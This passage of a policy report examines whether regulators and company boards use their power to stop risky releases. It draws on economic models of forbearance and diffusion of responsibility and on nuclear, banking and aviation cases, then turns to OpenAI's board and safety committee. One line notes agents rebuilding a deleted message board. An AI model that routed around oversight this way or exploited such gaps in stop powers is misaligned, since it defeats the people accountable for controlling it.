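The formula also treats a stop as all or nothing. The public might lose only 0.5 from a two-week delay, which would lower the threshold to about 0.5%. An overseer that can only ban a model will reasonably intervene less often than one that can also ask for two more weeks.

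Finally, p depends on how thoroughly the overseer has investigated the release. Suppose that 2% of all releases are dangerous. An overseer who knows nothing else about any of them, and who shares the public's threshold of 5%, will approve every release. Each approval is defensible on the available evidence. But a perfect test would save the public an average of 2 per release, so if testing costs less than that, the overseer was wrong not to test.

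### Protecting a reputation, or a market

Sometimes an overseer knows that a firm is in breach or in danger and still delays or softens its action. This is forbearance, which economists have studied mostly in banking. Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor, in *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993), traced it to the regulator's concern for its own reputation. In their model, the regulator knows more than the public about how good it is at judging banks. Closing a bank suggests that the regulator judged it badly, so a self-interested regulator may keep a bank open when the public would be better off if it closed.

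A similar problem could arise with AI. Suppose a careful regulator catches 90% of dangerous models before approving them, a careless one catches 50%, and the public thinks its regulator is equally likely to be either. The regulator then withdraws a model it had approved. The public now knows that it missed a danger, which a careless regulator does five times as often as a careful one. The public's estimate of the chance that it is careful falls from 50% to about 17%, even though the withdrawal was right. An official who expects to change jobs within the year may therefore prefer to ask the company to fix the model quietly.

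This somewhat weakens the case for licensing, because a body that has granted a licence has a decision to defend. A separate body with a veto over continued operation would have less to lose by admitting that the licence was a mistake.

A regulator that holds back to protect its reputation can still benefit the public. If closing one bank reveals that the regulator judges banks badly, depositors may withdraw their money from sound banks it also approved, and those banks may fail. The argument is weaker for AI developers, because a sound model still works even if customers lose confidence in the regulator and stop using it.

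Another reason for forbearance is the damage a stop would do. *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation* (Kahn and Santos, 2015), a preliminary paper, models regulators who cannot commit themselves in advance. In a crisis they support weak banks because closures would hurt society, so banks borrow too much. The same logic would apply to an AI model that hospitals and payment systems had come to rely on. If a needless stop now did the public 50 units of harm instead of 5, the public's own threshold for a stop would rise from 5% to 33%, and the regulator would be right to hesitate. A developer that foresaw this would have a reason to make its model indispensable quickly and to spend less on safety beforehand.

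### Several overseers who could each act

Suppose that Northmoor's board, its largest investor, the company that rents it computers, a national regulator and a foreign regulator can each stop a release. These five overseers may be no safer than one. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game with N players that illustrates why. Each player gains U if at least one of them acts, and each player who acts gives up K, which is less than U. If nobody acts, nobody gains U. Diekmann connects this result with the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described in 1968.

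No choice in this game is best regardless of what the others do. A player should act if nobody else will, and hold back if somebody else will. When the players are alike and cannot coordinate, the usual solution is for each to act with a certain probability. Let q be the probability that a player holds back. Acting brings U − K for certain. Holding back brings U unless all of the other N − 1 players also hold back, so it is worth U(1 − q^(N − 1)) on average. In equilibrium the two must be equal, which gives

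q = (K/U)^(1/(N − 1)).

The probability that nobody acts is q^N, or (K/U)^(N/(N − 1)).

Suppose K/U is 0.2, so the burden of acting is a fifth of the benefit it brings each overseer. With two overseers, each acts with a probability of 80%, and the chance that nobody acts is 4%. With five, the probability that each acts falls to 33%, and the chance that nobody acts rises to about 13%. That chance approaches 20% as the number of overseers grows. Each overseer's average payoff is U − K whatever the size of the group, so adding overseers makes none of them better off.

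Experiments support only part of this theory. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people in larger groups were less likely to volunteer, as the theory predicts, but how often nobody volunteered did not match the theory. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), people played the game once, in groups of 3 to about 100. Volunteering did not fall steadily as groups grew, and people mostly volunteered more than the theory predicts. So the rise from 4% to 13% illustrates an incentive and is not a forecast. Volunteering in a laboratory also costs only a little money, while a regulator who acts first may face a court case.

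Sharing the burden of acting can make a larger group more likely to act, rather than less. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), this may happen if the burden on each volunteer is low enough to start with and falls steeply as more players volunteer. If regulators in five countries all suspended a model on the same day, the developer would find it harder to punish each of them.

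The dilemma disappears if one body has a clear duty to act and everyone knows it. The other four can hold back, and the fifth knows that nobody will act in its place. It gets U − K if it acts and nothing if it doesn't, so it acts. But the others now depend entirely on that body. If its cost of acting is greater than its benefit, as it may be for an official with a threshold of 40%, nobody will stop the release.

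Overseers may also leave the work of finding dangers to others. Aghion and Tirole find that when several principals share the benefit of a good decision, each may put less effort into learning the facts. If the burden of effort grows with the square of the effort, this free-riding outweighs the advantage of having more people looking. But more overseers help if each can do a little checking with almost no effort and finds any further checking very hard. If five overseers each had an independent 30% chance of spotting a fault, there would be an 83% chance that at least one would spot it. Having several bodies to look for problems and one with a clear duty to act on them may therefore work better than having five that can do both.

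### Bodies adopted for appearance

The overseer may not have been created to stop things, though everything so far assumes it was. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many departments, rules and procedures because society considers them proper, whether or not they improve the work. An organisation with the expected structure gains legitimacy, money and protection from blame. Their examples include safety departments and No Smoking signs, which help an organisation avoid charges of negligence even if nobody enforces them. Another example is economic forecasts. Perhaps nobody reads or believes them, but if a plan fails, managers can use them to show investors that they were prudent.

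Rules that exist for outsiders often get in the way of daily work, so organisations let the work depart from the rules, a practice that Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Because real inspection would reveal the gap, organisations keep inspections few and ceremonial. Outsiders such as boards of trustees, accrediting agencies and government offices often go along with this, taking credentials and vague goals at face value because doing so is more stable and certain than checking.

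Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where outsiders find it hard to judge the results, as with schools and research units. A frontier developer's customers soon notice if a model writes bad software, but they can't easily tell whether it would help someone build a weapon. The safety work is therefore more likely than the engineering to become ceremonial. Northmoor could have a safety committee that meets every month and keeps careful minutes without ever affecting a launch.

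The members of such a committee need not be cynical. Meyer and Rowan say that the confidence people show in these organisations is not fraudulent and may bring out their best efforts. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall. Their article offers a theory with examples and suggests ways to test it, so it gives a reason to check whether a committee has any influence but does not prove that it has none.

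A committee adopted for appearance behaves differently from the overseers in the three models. Easier access to information would make the overseer in Aghion and Tirole's model study more, and better penalties would lower the official's threshold, but neither would do much to change how such a committee behaves. The committee might even welcome both changes, since a larger staff and stricter rules would make it look more serious.

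### Passivity, restraint and threats that work

None of this shows that Northmoor's board was passive when it approved all 40 releases. If the directors examined each model properly and the chance of danger was always below the public's threshold, they were right to approve, and their decisions were justified restraint.

An overseer may also hold back even when it knows of a better plan. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who deals with many subordinates over time and builds a reputation for overruling them only on important matters. She tolerates small disagreements so that they keep working hard. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because she knows what she is giving up. Her restraint depends on repeated dealings, since in a single encounter she would overrule the subordinate whenever she knew better. This reasoning could justify a board ignoring a dispute over prices or launch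 dates, but not a 20% chance of disaster.

A power may also go unused because it works as a threat. Suppose a developer gains 20 by skipping a month of tests and loses 100 if the regulator then stops its model. It will run the tests if it thinks the chance of a stop is above 20%. If every developer thinks so, they all run the tests and the regulator has nothing to stop. If developers come to believe the chance is only 10%, they will skip the tests, and the regulator may still not stop any models. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same point about warnings, which have little force if the recipients know that an order will never follow.

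Counting stops is therefore a poor way to judge an overseer. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that frequent stops may reflect either a watchful overseer or a laboratory that lets too many problems through. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative, and they treat a power to stop that nobody has used or tested as unproven. An investigator with access to the overseer's files could look for the following signs.

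| Why there were no stops | What the files would probably contain |
|---|---|
| Justified restraint | Estimates of the danger, made before each release and all below the public's threshold |
| A threat that works | Plans that developers changed or withdrew before a formal decision |
| Too little knowledge | The developer's summaries, few questions and approvals just before the deadline |
| Penalties that favour approval | Estimates well above the public's threshold, followed by approval |
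| Forbearance | A known breach and several extensions of the deadline for fixing it |
| Waiting for others | Letters from several bodies that knew of the danger and expected another to act |
| Appearance | Regular meetings and reports, but no plan that changed as a result |

These signs can overlap, and people who expect an investigation may write their files with one in mind. For example, an overseer that wants to approve a release can record a risk estimate of 4% when its staff believe the risk is 20%. Comparing its estimates with those of someone who gains nothing from the release would help reveal this.

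Outcomes are less useful than they seem as evidence of whether an overseer decided well. If an overseer correctly approves 100 releases that each have an independent 3% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. An overseer who wrongly approves five releases, each with an independent 20% chance of causing serious harm, still has about a 33% chance of seeing none.

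## What have regulators in other industries done with the power to stop?

Regulators' files are rarely public, but official inquiries often open them after a disaster or a near miss. Inquiries and agency records describe how regulators dealt with two nuclear plants, two banks and two airliners. Each regulator already had some legal power to intervene. In two of the six cases, the regulator ordered a stop before anyone died, and in the other four it held back or acted late.

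### One agency and two nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects commercial reactors and can order an operator to shut one down. In its first 28 years, it ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

On 24 March 1987, a regional office of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) heard that operators had been sleeping in the control room of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. A week later, the agency gave the owner 36 hours to shut down the plant's only running reactor. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reports that investigators had by then established that control room staff had at times slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, especially on the night shift, and that their managers knew or should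 have known.

Victor Stello, the agency's executive director, issued the order long before the investigation was complete. In *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, Stello (1988) told the commissioners that investigators had confirmed the tip early and delivered their full report on 9 December 1987, more than eight months after the order. Dave Lochbaum (2018) quotes Stello's reasoning in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*. Stello could not find "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, so he treated continued operation as an immediate threat, without having to show that an accident was likely.

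He also relied on the company's record. An NRC enforcement history lists a $200,000 penalty in June 1986 for a control rod error and a $50,000 penalty in February 1987 for firing an employee whose activities were protected by law. Smaller sanctions had already failed to change the company's behavior.

The stop lasted about two years for one reactor and longer for the other. The commissioners then voted 3 to 0 to lift the order, as the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported. By then the company had replaced managers from the control room shifts up to the chief executive, hiring about half the new ones from outside. The NRC also proposed a fine of $1.25 million, then a record, but two years without selling electricity from the plant probably cost the owner far more.

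The NRC came close to issuing a second order in 2001, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the steel lid of the vessel that holds the reactor core. The cooling water contains boric acid, which can eat through the lid if the water leaks. That spring, inspections at another plant found large cracks running around several nozzles. Such a crack could make a nozzle snap off, letting the cooling water escape.

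In August the NRC asked the operators of the 12 reactors most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, or explain why it was safe to wait. An inspection meant shutting down the reactor. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March.

The NRC had good reason to suspect a leak in a part of the reactor where its rules allowed none. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had them too. In September NRC staff concluded that the plant met only one of the five safety principles they applied. On 21 November a senior official sent the commissioners a draft shutdown order.

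About a week later, GAO found, the NRC told FirstEnergy about the draft order and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it. The next day, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler (598°F instead of 605°F) and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing". The NRC accepted them and learned only later that the operator would also have other duties.

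The NRC's own risk estimate gave this decision little support. The agency put the chance of a nozzle accident at 1 in 50 per year and the chance that such an accident would damage the reactor core at 1 in 370, which together give a yearly risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500. Under its guidance on licence changes, the NRC would generally refuse a change that added 1 in 100,000 or more to that risk, so the estimate was over five times the limit. For the seven weeks in question, it calculated a risk of 1 in 200,000, ten times the level in its guidance on relaxing technical rules. (Seven weeks' share of the yearly figure would be higher, about 1 in 140,000.) NRC officials answered that the risk was temporary and that they had accepted much higher risks at other plants.

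On 7 March 2002, during the shutdown, FirstEnergy found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Acid had eaten through six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a lining less than a third of an inch thick remained at that spot. It was not designed to hold the pressure and had begun to bulge.

The NRC's Inspector General investigated the delay and blamed it on a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown and an informal demand for absolute proof of danger before the agency would close a plant. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), rejected most of this on behalf of the commissioners in *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He pointed out that the relevant experts had all agreed that waiting until February raised no significant safety concern. They had been judging the cracks, which turned out to be about as bad as they had predicted, and did not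 know about the hole.

This is a fair defence of the people who made the decision, but a weaker one of the agency. NRC inspectors had already seen boric acid on the lid and air monitors clogged with it, but had not recognised what this might mean. French regulators had taken the same kind of cracking more seriously for years. GAO could find no evidence for or against a financial motive, because the NRC had kept no record of key meetings and did not explain its decision in writing for a year.

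The argument over proof matters more for other regulators. GAO called the NRC's position a "Catch-22" because the agency could not prove there was a leak without an inspection, and an inspection required a shutdown. Meserve replied that the draft order did not require proof of a leak, since a lack of reasonable assurance would have been enough. If he was right, the NRC could have ordered a shutdown in 2001 on the same legal ground it used in 1987.

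Several differences might explain this. The danger of sleeping operators at Peach Bottom was obvious, whereas the danger at Davis-Besse depended on estimates of how fast cracks grow. Peach Bottom's owner had a bad record, while the NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer throughout the years of corrosion. The deadline was also hard to defend. The Inspector General found that staff had chosen 31 December for practical reasons and struggled to explain why it was any safer than 1 January. FirstEnergy could therefore bargain over the date without having to show that the plant was safe.

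The draft order brought the Davis-Besse shutdown forward by about six weeks, so the threat partly worked even though the regulator failed to act.

The NRC was not consistent at Peach Bottom either. In 2007 it learned that guards there were sleeping on duty, but it neither shut the plant nor fined anyone. Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, saw this as the same offence treated in opposite ways. The comparison is a little unfair, because a sleeping guard is less likely to cause a nuclear accident than a sleeping reactor operator.

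### Two banks with long lists of warnings

Credit Suisse's supervisors had plenty of information about the bank. The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) had about 40 full-time staff working on Switzerland's two largest banks, and it carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022. According to FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), it told the bank to fix 382 problems as a result of these reviews, 113 of them high-risk or critical.

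From 2012, FINMA also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals, and filed 16 criminal charges. It made the bank hold extra capital (money to absorb losses) and restricted some of its business. These measures were not enough to stop customers losing confidence after years of scandals and losses. By mid-March 2023 they had withdrawn so much money that the bank was about to become insolvent. On 19 March its rival UBS agreed to take it over, with help from the Swiss state.

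Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that FINMA "never pulled the top rung", meaning that it never used its strongest power. Investment Executive's *A series of unfortunate events doomed Credit Suisse* quotes FINMA as saying that it had "exhausted its options and legal powers". Both descriptions may be accurate. A bank supervisor's strongest power is to revoke the bank's licence, and FINMA would have had trouble justifying that while Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements, as it did until the crisis. For the same reason, a rule that forces supervisors to act when capital falls below a set level (known in the US as prompt corrective action) would not have applied. Closing the bank early might also have started the panic that FINMA wanted to avoid.

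FINMA could order a change of strategy only after showing that the strategy created risks the bank had not sufficiently limited, for example by holding enough capital. FINMA (2024) listed tools that its foreign counterparts had and it lacked, including fines, a system for holding senior managers responsible and the ability to step in earlier.

Regulators have a reason to blame the law for their failures, so parliament's own inquiry is a useful check. In the Swiss Parliament's *Lessons from the Credit Suisse Crisis* (2024), the committee mainly blamed years of mismanagement at the bank and found that no misconduct by the authorities had caused the crisis. It also criticised FINMA for relaxing the bank's capital requirements and regretted that its supervision had not been more effective. FINMA says a 2013 law obliged it to grant some relief of this kind, which weakened the parent bank. More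 power to fine managers would not have solved that problem.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in the US in the same month with 31 open supervisory warnings, three times the average for similar banks, according to regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). The bank had over $200 billion in assets, and its failure cost the fund that insures American deposits an estimated $16.1 billion, as beSpacific reported.

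The US Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank within seven weeks of the bank's failure. In the covering letter, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure a "textbook case of mismanagement", faulted the bank's directors, and added that its own supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". The review identifies two separate mistakes. Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. When they did find problems, the Federal Reserve (2023) said in announcing the results, they did too little to get them fixed. More inspections would help with the first mistake, but might only add to the list of unresolved warnings if the second continued.

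Michael Barr, who led the review, also blamed a change of policy: "a shift in the stance of supervisory policy impeded effective supervision" (quoted by bankregblog in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*). Barr became head of supervision only in 2022, so he was partly judging his predecessors. The Federal Reserve's Inspector General later did a separate review, which the Fed's own head of supervision staff said reinforced Barr's findings.

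At both banks the supervisors told managers what was wrong, and the managers left much of it unfixed. However, FINMA's figures do not show how many of the 382 problems the bank fixed on time. That number would be a better measure of FINMA's influence than the total.

### Two airliners

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground every American aircraft of a given type if it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to recur. In January 2013 it used this power on the Boeing 787, then a new long-distance airliner. A battery caught fire in a parked 787 in Boston on 7 January. Nine days later another battery failure forced a 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan. The FAA grounded the type the same day, and authorities abroad did the same, leaving about 50 aircraft idle worldwide.

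Five days before the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013, the US transport secretary said publicly that he would happily fly on one. Officials reversed their position after a second battery failure, even though nobody knew why the batteries were overheating. In April the FAA approved a redesign that would contain a battery fire, still without knowing the cause. The FAA could act without first explaining the fault, and Boeing had to make the aircraft safe against it.

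The FAA was slower with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

A 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives blamed Boeing for wrong assumptions about how pilots would react and for withholding information, and it blamed the FAA for grossly inadequate oversight. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, who acted on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, though official guidance assumed pilots would react within four. Some of the employees with FAA duties knew of the result, but the agency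 did not hear about it.

Delegation explains why the FAA approved the aircraft without understanding the software, but it does not fully explain the agency's response to the first crash. By December 2018 an FAA analysis had estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The NRC had reasoned the same way at Davis-Besse, where officials accepted a high risk because they expected it to be brief. The lining of the Davis-Besse lid held for seven weeks, but a second 737 MAX crashed before the new software was ready.

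The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. China had already done so on 11 March, and the European Union on 12 March.

### A power that stayed in reserve

The British Treasury has a reserve power to direct the Bank of England but, as far as is publicly known, has never issued a formal direction. The Bank of England Act 1946, which brought the Bank into public ownership, lets the Treasury give the Bank any directions it thinks necessary in the public interest, after consulting the governor.

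For most of the period, the Treasury had little need to direct the Bank of England, so neither passivity nor the threat of a direction is a good explanation for its apparent restraint. Until 1997 the chancellor, who heads the Treasury, decided interest rates anyway, so the government could usually get what it wanted without a formal direction. A governor who disagreed also knew that the Treasury could win in the end. In 1998 Parliament gave the Bank control of interest rates and removed monetary policy from the Treasury's power to direct the Bank. It gave the Treasury a separate power over interest rates for extreme economic circumstances, which requires Parliament's approval to stay in force. The Treasury does not seem to have used that power either.

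The case has limited relevance to private companies. The Bank gains nothing by defying the Treasury, whereas an AI developer may gain billions from a launch. There is also no government department that already makes the developer's decisions by other means.

### What separated the stops from the delays

The table sets the six cases side by side.

| Case | What the regulator knew | Legal threshold for acting | Cost of stopping | Political support | Who decided |
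|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom, stopped in 1987 | Reports of sleeping operators, confirmed within a week | No reasonable assurance of safety | About two years or more without output | Commissioners kept the order in force for two years | Victor Stello |
| Boeing 787, stopped in 2013 | Two battery failures in nine days | An unsafe condition likely to recur | About 50 aircraft idle for three months | Transport secretary changed his mind and backed it | The FAA's administrator |
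| Davis-Besse, delayed in 2001 | Cracks at all six similar reactors, but no confirmed leak | Disputed: lack of assurance, or proof of a leak | An unplanned shutdown of one reactor | Reducing unnecessary burdens on industry was an official goal | The head of the NRC's reactor office, with key meetings unrecorded |
| Boeing 737 MAX, delayed until 2019 | One crash and an estimate of about 15 more | An unsafe condition likely to recur | Hundreds of aircraft idle | Congress had favoured delegation to manufacturers | The FAA's acting administrator |
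| Credit Suisse, no closure before 2023 | 382 problems found in five years | For strategy, proof of risks the bank had not sufficiently limited | Possible panic at a global bank | Parliament had not granted the power to fine | FINMA's board on the largest questions |
| Silicon Valley Bank, no forceful action before 2023 | 31 open warnings | Unsafe or unsound practices | Possible panic among depositors | Policy had moved towards lighter supervision | Shared between Washington and San Francisco |

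Whether a regulator stopped a company or delayed may depend more on the kind of information it had than on the amount. FINMA knew far more about Credit Suisse than the NRC knew about Peach Bottom after a week, yet FINMA was the one that delayed. A sleeping operator or a burning battery is one vivid fact that an official can explain to a judge or a minister in a sentence. At the banks and at Davis-Besse, officials had to combine many weaker signs into an overall judgement, and the company could dispute each sign separately.

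What officials treat as sufficient proof may matter as much as the wording of the law, since the two FAA cases had the same legal threshold but different outcomes. Stello asked whether he could still be confident in the plant, while some of his successors, if the Inspector General is right, asked whether they could prove a plant was leaking. Uncertainty counts against the company under Stello's approach and in its favor under the later one.

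Financial cost does not explain the outcomes well. The Peach Bottom shutdown was expensive, and an early inspection at Davis-Besse would have been fairly cheap. Whether officials can undo a stop may be more important. A reactor can restart and an aircraft can return to service, but a bank that loses its depositors' confidence may never reopen. Costs also multiply when many companies share a fault. After the discovery at Davis-Besse, an energy official worried about long closures elsewhere told Nuclear Engineering International that losing half of the country's reactors for six months would nearly double the need for natural gas, and added, "It can't be done."

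Political support is the hardest of the five to measure, because officials seldom write down that they fear a minister's reaction. The clearest evidence in these cases is Barr's finding about the change of policy, which describes a general mood more than any one blocked decision.

Naming the person who decides may help, but it is not enough. Stello put his name to his reasons. At Davis-Besse, the Inspector General also identified the head of the reactor office as the official who decided. He told investigators that he had never intended to issue the draft order because he lacked the legal basis. Meserve reported that no senior colleague remembered the official raising that doubt. GAO's consultants found that the NRC had no guidelines on how decisions in general were made or who made them. If the official had written down his reasons in November 2001, investigators could have tested both his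 explanation and the one that the order was withheld to save FirstEnergy money.

Six cases cannot show which of the five factors matters most, because several of the factors changed together. The two NRC cases come closest to a fair comparison because they involved the same agency and the same law, though they were 14 years apart.

### The cases nobody investigates

Inquiries usually follow failures, so they give a poor idea of how often regulators succeed, as the events of 2001 show. After receiving a written request, the operators of ten of the twelve reactors that worried the NRC most planned to inspect by the deadline. The operator of the eleventh agreed to shut down in mid-January. Davis-Besse was the only one of the twelve to lead to a draft order or become famous. Lochbaum (2016), usually a critic of the NRC, thought in *Rapid Regulator Response* that the scandal had overshadowed a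 "stellar performance" by the regulator.

The record of a single accident can mislead readers about how well a regulator's warnings work. Suppose a regulator warns 200 dangerous plants over ten years, and 190 make repairs. The other ten ignore the warning, and each has a 10% chance of a serious accident. One accident is likely, and investigators will find a warning that nobody enforced. If a second regulator sends the same 200 warnings and every plant ignores them, about 20 plants will have accidents, and investigators will find the same kind of record at each. Anyone who reads only one record will think the two regulators equally weak, though the second regulator's plants have about 20 times as many accidents.

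The missing cases could also make regulators look better than they are. A stop that was probably unnecessary may lead to a lawsuit, but seldom to a public inquiry with access to every document. Nobody knows whether Peach Bottom or the 787 would have had a fatal accident if regulators had not stopped them. Both cases show that regulators were willing to act, but they are weaker evidence that acting saved lives.

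A better study would start with every serious warning a regulator issued in a given period, including those that led to quiet repairs, and track the outcome of each. The NRC's 12 reactors are a small example. Researchers could do the same with FINMA's 382 findings if the agency published what became of each.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

AI differs from these industries, most obviously in speed, so some of their lessons apply more strongly and others less. The NRC took a week to close Peach Bottom, and the FAA took nine days to ground the 787 after the first fire, which was quick for government agencies. But OpenAI's agents rebuilt their deleted message board within days. A fault in a widely used model could also affect many customers at once, whereas the hole at Davis-Besse grew for years in one place. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that supervisors have little real control if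 a system is replaced by a newer one before they finish inspecting it.

Credit Suisse is the closest case in this respect. FINMA blamed digital communication for how quickly money left the bank, and some of the crisis plans it had approved a year earlier did not work in practice. Regulators may not get the few weeks to negotiate that the NRC had with FirstEnergy.

Once a model's weights are public or stolen, a stop that comes after an accident, as the grounding of the 737 MAX did, might be too late. But a short delay before release is easy to undo, more like grounding an aircraft than closing a bank, and that should make regulators more willing to order one.

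China and the European Union could ban the 737 MAX from their own airspace without asking the FAA, so the FAA's hesitation did not keep the aircraft flying over Europe. A government can similarly try to keep a foreign AI model off its own market. But it cannot use that power to stop a training run or the private use of a model in another country, and the effects of either could still cross the border.

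There are also very few frontier developers. The US had 104 licensed reactors in 2004, so closing one removed less than 1% of them. Switzerland had only two large global banks, and FINMA called the loss of one a "traumatic event" for the country's financial industry. A regulator who stops one of a handful of AI developers would be closer to FINMA's position, and would also have to worry that the company's rivals would gain from the delay. The NRC could judge Davis-Besse partly by what inspectors had found at six similar reactors. A regulator judging the first model of a new generation would have no similar models to compare it with, unless a rival's model had already shown the same fault, and then the regulator may have to consider stopping both.

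## Can a company's own board stop its laboratory?

A board of directors has some advantages over a regulator. It can ask the company's staff for any document and can stop a model without first satisfying a judge. But directors depend on others for their seats, and at some frontier developers the chief executive they would be overruling can remove them.

### What the law allows and what it requires

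OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are incorporated in Delaware, like most large American companies. Delaware law puts a company's business under the direction of its board. The directors choose the chief executive and can dismiss them at any time, though the company may then owe severance pay. The directors can also reserve particular decisions for themselves. Northmoor's directors could resolve, for example, that nobody may restart a test after a serious incident without their vote, which would work like a licence.

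Directors who refuse a launch run little legal risk. Under a doctrine called the business judgment rule, Delaware courts rarely second-guess directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the decision. If a three-month delay cost Northmoor $300 million, shareholders who sued the board would probably lose, so fear of a lawsuit is a weak reason for a board to approve everything.

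The law requires boards to do much less than it allows. In *Caremark* (1996), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. They can breach this duty by setting up no system, or by having one and knowingly ignoring the information it provides. Carelessness isn't enough for a breach, and most claims against directors under this rule fail.

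Later rulings gave the duty more force where safety is central to the business. Blue Bell, which makes only ice cream, sold products contaminated with listeria in 2015, and three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim against the directors go ahead. The Court of Chancery did the same with a claim against Boeing's directors in 2021. The shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had treated the Lion Air crash largely as a public relations problem.

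Neither ruling followed a trial. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The money went to Boeing, because shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf. The claim therefore covered the company's losses from the crashes, not the 346 deaths. A developer that can do far more harm than it is worth likewise stands to lose less than the harm it causes, and the oversight duty does little to correct that incentive.

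The duty is also easier to satisfy than it sounds. A monthly safety report that left out the four failed tests would probably protect Northmoor's directors, provided they didn't know about the omission. Because the duty is mainly about obeying the law, it has less force where no law forbids a dangerous release. Shareholders would have a stronger case if a model broke into another company's computers.

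### OpenAI's board, before and after 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control when the organisation later set up a for-profit arm. On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, as Caputo recounts. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

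The directors had complete formal authority, but the staff could take most of the company's value elsewhere. Caputo cites the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita, who argues that a chief executive will remove any internal check that lacks its own power base in the company's structure.

The episode is weaker evidence about whether a board can stop a model. The directors explained very little at the time, and a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that worries about product safety had not caused it. Employees who would resign over the loss of a popular chief executive might well accept a month's delay to a launch.

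OpenAI's current check is its Safety and Security Committee, created in 2024. At first the committee only made recommendations, and Altman was one of its leaders, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*. The committee became much stronger when OpenAI restructured in 2025. The company wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could object, and OpenAI accepted conditions in return for their consent.

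The main conditions appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the new company, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most work) benefits all of humanity. They must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
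- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- A contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

On paper, this is a strong override power. The committee could stop a release on a suspicion, whereas the Commerce Department would need proof of a billion dollars in damage under Anthropic's draft bill.

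The committee has also used this power. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of legal and AI policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, he added that the committee's requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. Kolter had some reason to make the committee look effective, since Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. But he was testifying in court, and there is no comparable evidence for any other frontier developer's board.

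His testimony partly answers Weissman, a critic who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the company. The answer would be stronger if OpenAI said which models the committee delayed, for how long and why.

The committee has explicit power to halt releases. It also oversees the "development" of models, but whether it can veto a training run or an internal test probably depends on the wording of the contract, which OpenAI has not published.

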